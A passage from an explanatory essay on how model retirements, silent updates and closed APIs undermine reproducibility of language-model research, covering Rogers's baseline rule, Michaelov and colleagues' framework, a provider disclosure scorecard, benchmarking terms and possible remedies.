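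The withdrawals left several questions open, including whether MiniMax M2.1 or Gemma 3 12B gives more consistent lists. MiniMax M2.1 ranked first for consistency, but on only three prompts, while Gemma 3 12B came a close second on 22. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, each model kept its rank only 68% of the time. Testing both on more prompts could settle the question, but they were among the four models withdrawn.

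After 27 attempts with DeepSeek v3.1 produced nothing, Sarkar had also concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were inaccessible. It later emerged that Sarkar's program stopped waiting for any reply after 60 seconds. One current model needed 78 seconds for a similar task, so the time limit is a plausible cause. Confirming this would require running DeepSeek v3.1 again with a longer limit, but the provider had withdrawn that model too. Sarkar retracted the conclusion but could not replace it.

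But Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' lists. The test prompts contained markings that show which rules a correct list should include, so checking the saved lists for accuracy required no new requests. On average, the models found 86% of the marked items. A more consistent model was not always more accurate. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, but it found 84% of the items and Ministral found 94%.

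Sarkar writes that Gemma 3 12B can no longer be queried for the study or by its reviewers. That is true of the endpoint the study used, but the model's weights are public, so a reviewer with suitable hardware could run their own copy. The copy might behave a little differently from the model the endpoint served.

### Rerunning and reanalysis

A saved dataset contains instructions $x_i$ and the replies $y_i$ that the model gave. If someone thinks of a better scoring rule $f$, they can always compute

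$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i, y_i),$$

whether or not the model still exists. They can't obtain a reply to a new instruction, or a reply to an old one under a different setting. $N$ is also fixed, so a small sample stays small.

When Chen and colleagues revisited their comparison of ChatGPT's March and June 2023 versions, they could recheck the code in their saved replies, but to address the objection about prime numbers, they had to ask the models new questions. They could do this in 2023 because OpenAI still served both snapshots.

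OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 in March 2026 and scheduled gpt-4-0613 to shut down on 23 October. Once gpt-4-0613 is gone, researchers can't try the different prompts that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to restore its performance on prime numbers. They also can't add to the 20 requests in the test that required GPT-4 to use only words with a given letter.

According to Sarkar, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from one of their studies after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Others could inspect the study's data and code but could not repeat the step that had produced the data. Running the prompts on a newer model doesn't solve the problem. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out that if the results differ, there is no way to tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

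Suspect data is hard to replace for the same reason. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025 affected, or may have affected, five Claude models. Anthropic had retired all five from its own platforms by 5 August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. A researcher who collected answers from Sonnet 4 during the routing fault could have replaced them until 15 June 2026. Since then, unless another cloud company still offers the model, the researcher could only discard the doubtful answers or keep them with a warning.

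A provider can also withdraw a setting while the model stays available. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests to that version fail if they include it. Earlier versions still accept temperatures other than the default, but only for models older than Claude 4.7. A study that ran Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 can therefore be repeated only through an earlier version of the API.

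### Why providers retire models and what they keep

OpenAI has given various reasons for withdrawing models. It told Codex users that the shutdown would let it invest more in its latest models. In September 2025 it cited declining use of older models, and in April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure describes the general public and is a poor guide to research use, since GPT-4o was the second most common model in Wolfrath and colleagues' papers.

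Anthropic gives a more specific reason in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*: the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Retiring old models frees capacity for new ones.

Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In an earlier version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year from launch. The current minimum is 60 days' notice, and Anthropic often gives little more. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired the model on 5 August, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. A researcher who begins a study in a model's last months may well lose access to the model before the reviewers respond.

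A developer may keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this was more than he had seen from any other AI lab, but that much remained to be done to preserve access.

The commitment gives researchers no right to use the preserved models. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model is retired, and says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Even with access, running the preserved weights would not reproduce everything a study observed. The faults of August 2025 were in the routing and software around the models, so a later run from the same weights wouldn't reproduce them.

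Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it doesn't commit to doing the same for other models.

Some customers may be able to arrange with OpenAI's sales team to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for them after its shutdown date. A well-funded laboratory might extend a study this way, but reviewers who wanted to check the result would need their own arrangement.

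## Whether closed models can support scientific claims

Providers can change or withdraw a closed model, and outsiders can't inspect it. Some researchers therefore argue that no study should have to include one. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023), natural language processing researcher Anna Rogers proposed a rule for peer reviewers: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A baseline is a system that researchers compare with a new method to show that the method is an improvement.

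Rogers calls a model "open" if anyone can download it, run it offline and share it, even after the developer stops offering it, and if the developer documents the training data of each version. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if the developer has published enough code, data and detail for others to train it again. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, qualifies, although training it would take a supercomputer. A researcher says in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough. We Need Truly Open Source AI Models* that people who download an open-weight model still can't see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. An open-weight model with secret training data would fail Rogers's test, as a closed model would.

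### Rogers's argument

Suppose a student invents a training method that raises a small open model's score on an instruction-following test from 60% to 70%. A reviewer asks how GPT-4 does, and it scores 80%. GPT-4 may be larger, have more training data, have seen the test questions or already use a similar method. OpenAI doesn't disclose which, so the 80% has no bearing on whether the student's method works. The useful comparison is with the same small model trained without the method. For the same reasons, if GPT-4 had scored 65%, the student still couldn't credit the method for beating it.

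Testing a closed model can also compromise the benchmark. The provider may keep the prompts and train its next model on them, and that model might then score well without any general improvement. OpenAI stopped using API data for training by default on 1 March 2023, but Rogers points out that researchers had been submitting public benchmarks since 2020. Even with an opt-out, one careless researcher can expose a benchmark that someone else built. The developer can also fix the specific failures that researchers publish.

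Rogers accepts that a closed model's score shows what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve, and that such an upper bound can motivate research. Her post also makes the broader claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied", which is hard to reconcile with her later statement that independent analysis of commercial systems is strictly necessary. The rule is easier to defend because it limits only what reviewers can demand, and researchers can still test whatever they like.

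### Reasons to study them anyway

Many people depend on closed models. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports research that found closed models account for about 80% of use. Whether these models follow instructions matters to their users, even if nobody outside the company can explain why they do or don't. Michaelov and colleagues likewise support using deployed closed models to study effects on people and possible harms.

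Closed models are also often the strongest. According to research that Eastwood describes, open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and then quickly catch up. If researchers tested only weaker models, they might conclude that language models can't follow some kind of instruction when a closed model already does. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers to watch for this kind of generalization from models of one size to language models in general. Rogers proposes claiming only an improvement over the best open model.

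Whether a study needs an open or a closed model depends on what it claims, so the popularity of closed models doesn't make them a substitute for open ones. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models.

### Three problems and six goals

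In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues set out which kinds of claim a closed model can support. They describe three problems:

- **Versioning:** a past result is informative about a model only if its name still refers to the same system.
- **Credit assignment:** outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from something around it, such as a hidden prompt.
- **Information restriction:** the provider doesn't return the information that the analysis needs.

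Michaelov and colleagues illustrate information restriction with grammar. The most reliable way to test whether a model can write grammatical text is to compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A similar test of instruction following would compare the probabilities of a compliant reply and one that breaks the instruction by a single word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21, that returns probabilities for text the researcher chooses. A researcher can ask the model which sentence is correct, but that is a different task that favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

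Their main table covers six research goals.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only if researchers can mitigate versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if they can mitigate versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if they can mitigate all three problems | Yes |
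| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

The row on comparing models is stricter than the paper's text. Michaelov and colleagues say that if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, but could not explain why one does better. The conditions a claim must meet therefore depend on whether it is about the served system or the language model inside it.

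### "A model can do this"

Suppose a researcher claims that a closed model can name five causes of stress in under 50 words without commas. One saved reply that meets these requirements is enough to establish the claim, and the result still holds after the provider retires the model. The same reply also refutes any claim that no language model can do the task.

But a single success says little about reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

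$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n = 100$ attempts is 63%. A researcher who tries a hundred times and prints the best reply may therefore be describing a system that fails 99% of the time, so the paper should report the number of attempts. ACL Rolling Review lists reporting the best result from an unknown number of trials, including trials of different prompts, as a flaw in a paper.

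One reply also can't show that the model handles instructions unlike any in its training data. Rogers discusses a fable that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the King James Bible about a peanut butter sandwich stuck in a video recorder (VCR). The combination was odd, but the biblical style and the household advice may both have been common in the training data. When Rogers and her colleagues accidentally typed "CVR", ChatGPT still used the biblical style but gave generic advice on wiping something sticky off an electrical device. A good reply to an unusual prompt is therefore weak evidence of generalisation when nobody outside the company knows the training data.

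### "Model A follows instructions better than model B"

Suppose model A satisfies every instruction in 86% of IFEval's 541 prompts and model B does so in 78%. The standard error of this 8-point difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the researcher sent both models the same prompts in the same week with comparable settings, the result supports a claim about the two systems as served that week. That claim may be enough for someone choosing between them.

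The result doesn't show that A contains the better language model. B's provider might add a hidden instruction to be brief. If that instruction made B fail 43 minimum-length prompts it would otherwise have passed, it would account for the whole gap. Rerunning the test next month wouldn't reveal this, because the instruction would probably still be there. Michaelov and colleagues also warn against comparing a product that can search the web with a language model on its own.

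### "Training method M caused the gain"

Suppose a provider says that method M improved instruction following in its latest model. Outsiders can test the old and new snapshots and confirm the improvement, but they can't attribute it to M, because the provider may also have changed the training data or the system prompt. To isolate M's effect, someone has to train the model with and without M while keeping everything else the same, preferably several times with different random seeds. With a closed model, only the provider can run the full experiment.

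A closed model can still help with such an experiment on other models. Sharma and colleagues compared learning from answers with learning from preferences by training open-weight models on data from GPT-4 and other hosted models. Their causal claim was about the trained models, and the hosted models' saved outputs served as fixed data. The checklist that Michaelov and colleagues propose fits this distinction because its questions apply only to systems that a paper makes general claims about.

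A hosted judge in the same experiment needs more scrutiny because it may favour models trained on its own answers, which can create an apparent gain that people wouldn't see. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to check whether a paper has validated its model judges for the task.

Open weights don't guarantee a sound causal claim either. A researcher who downloads two finished models and credits the difference between them to M may be wrong, because their training data may also differ. Michaelov and colleagues recommend models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also publish the data, training code and intermediate versions.

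### Whether the framework is too strict for dated snapshots

To solve the versioning problem, Michaelov and colleagues say, a provider must let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give credible assurance that it does both. This standard requires more than a dated snapshot, and they know of no provider that meets it.

The questions on their checklist are whether the system is clearly identified, stable and available for others to check. For a model available only through an API, the answer is generally no, unless the provider specifically guarantees the stability of the complete system, including its filters and its method of choosing tokens. A "no" doesn't automatically disqualify a paper, but the paper then needs a strong justification. Their examples are studies of how people interact with widely used systems, and studies of larger systems of people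 and machines that nobody could replicate exactly.

Much of their evidence is about differences between separately named versions, such as the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that a snapshot changes under a fixed name.

The monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues is more relevant. Their results for OpenAI's endpoints are compatible with up to about 0.4 changes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change during a one-month study is

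$$1 - e^{-0.4/12} \approx 3\%,$$

and over a year it is about 33%. These figures cover only changes large enough for the detector to notice, at one provider. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 are a reminder that replies can get worse while a model's name stays the same.

A short study of one snapshot shouldn't need a guarantee covering the complete system. The researcher can send the same control prompts at the beginning and end, report how much the results changed, and limit the claim to that snapshot, provider and period. A drift of one or two points could account for all of a one-point effect, but only a small part of a ten-point effect. Requiring the guarantee makes more sense for claims that others should be able to test years later, because the provider will probably have retired the snapshot by then. It also makes sense for claims about the language model itself, because even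 a stable snapshot can include a hidden prompt.

### What providers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, gives a rough idea of how far providers meet these conditions. It has 29 questions for providers on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and links between safety evaluations and served models. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the highest total (23), followed by Cohere (22) and Anthropic (20), and Meta had the lowest (8). Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it.

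| Property | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that can pin a snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated version by a fixed API name | 1 |
| Lets outsiders tie a response to the evaluated version | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced its results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested model, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest values across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when a provider names the exact snapshot, its statement is unverified.

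The scorecard covers safety reports, but a published instruction-following score has the same weakness if it comes without a fixed version name. A researcher who gets a lower score from the API can't tell whether the provider tested a different version.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that better model identification is feasible. Replicate, which hosts models, names each deployment by a hash computed from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different hash. They say an evaluator can use the hash to verify later that the served model is identical. This is somewhat optimistic, because the evaluator still has to trust the host to run the version it names. With a closed model, the evaluator also has no copy of the model from which to compute the hash.

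One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified them but did not score the providers again, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would agree. The paper also gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes by version as four in the text but three in the score beside it. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little. The finding that no provider lets outsiders tie a response to an evaluation is more reliable, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers searched for one. But it covers only what providers publish, not how carefully they track versions internally.

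### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders could make up for some of this missing information with their own tests, but some providers' terms may restrict them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, banning use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall judge that this language could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

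The count of six therefore includes one clear restriction and five possible ones. A university group that publishes a comparison isn't obviously developing a competing product, and companies such as Artificial Analysis routinely publish benchmark results for these models. The paper's only example of enforcement is Anthropic revoking API access for OpenAI, a direct competitor, in July 2025. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The clauses are a more realistic worry for researchers at companies that build their own models.

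Switching to an open-weight model hosted by another company doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Together AI, which hosts many such models, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The safe harbour would remove a legal risk but wouldn't give researchers any more information about the system they are testing.

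### Which remedy solves which problem

| Remedy | Versioning | Credit assignment | Information restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log prompts, outputs and dates | Shows when results may no longer apply | No | No |
| Add an open-weight baseline | Solved for the baseline only | Solved for the baseline only | Mostly solved for the baseline only |
| Keep old snapshots | Yes, if the provider preserves the whole system | No | No |
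| Give researchers special access | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Change venue rules | No, but can limit claims | No, but can limit claims | No, but can limit claims |

Logging takes little effort and should be routine. A useful log includes the exact model name, the company that served it, the settings, every prompt and reply, and the dates. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even an approximate model version and date help readers recognise when they should not expect the same behaviour.

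Later researchers can rerun an open-weight baseline to check their setup against the original. Suppose a study reports 70% for an open-weight model and 85% for a closed one. If a second group also gets 70% from the same weights, it has good reason to think that its prompts and checking program match the original ones. If it then gets 78% from a newer closed model, a difference in setup is less likely to explain the drop from 85%. The baseline doesn't make the original closed model's 85% reproducible, though.

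For this to work, researchers need a private copy of the weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest cheap hosted access for those without the hardware and say it resolves the versioning problem. But the audits of hosted models found that some endpoints differed from the published weights or changed over time.

Keeping old snapshots available would address versioning, but Rogers doubts that companies have much incentive to do it. Retiring a model leaves them with fewer systems to defend against attack and less old software to maintain. Cloud companies sometimes offer a model for longer than its developer does. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Amazon Bedrock's planned retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku was 143 days later than Anthropic's. But the cloud company may serve a different system from the developer's. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's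 API does not.

Special access for researchers is the only remedy in the table that could solve all three problems for a closed model. A provider could let approved researchers query a fixed language model without hidden prompts or filters and see the probability it assigns to any text they choose. OpenAI offered something close to this with the original GPT-3, which Michaelov and colleagues describe as a hosted language model without a surrounding system. The main drawback is that the provider decides who gets access and might not admit a critic or a paper's reviewer. If only approved researchers can repeat an experiment, fewer people can check it.

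Public facilities avoid this dependence on the developer. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, host widely used open-weight models and give researchers free remote access to the models' internal states. Remote models can therefore be open to inspection, but these facilities don't help anyone study the internals of GPT-6 Astra.

Disclosure rules would place a smaller burden on providers. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers report changes to components such as system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period. Under their proposal, providers would also update their documentation if a system's answers to a fixed set of prompts changed too much, and repeat their full evaluation after a large change in capability. Researchers would then know when to repeat their tests, though they still couldn't return to the old system. The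 proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

Conferences and journals can change what researchers claim about a closed model, though they can't make the model more stable. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that they can reasonably request a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". This is more flexible than Rogers's rule. A paper that claims to have built the best instruction-following system available would have to include closed models, while a paper that claims only that M improves training would not. The ACL, the association that organizes these conferences, also encourages authors who need language models for their research to use open ones.

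Michaelov and colleagues recommend that editors consider making their checklist part of submission. They also regard conclusions that go beyond what a closed model can support as valid grounds for rejecting a paper. Apart from ACL Rolling Review's guidance on baselines, they knew of no venue with a policy on studying closed models.

The effect of reproducibility rules depends largely on how reviewers apply them. ACL Rolling Review doesn't require reviewers to run any code, and its reproducibility score mainly reflects whether a paper gives enough detail to repeat the experiments. A carefully documented paper could therefore score well even if the provider has retired the model.
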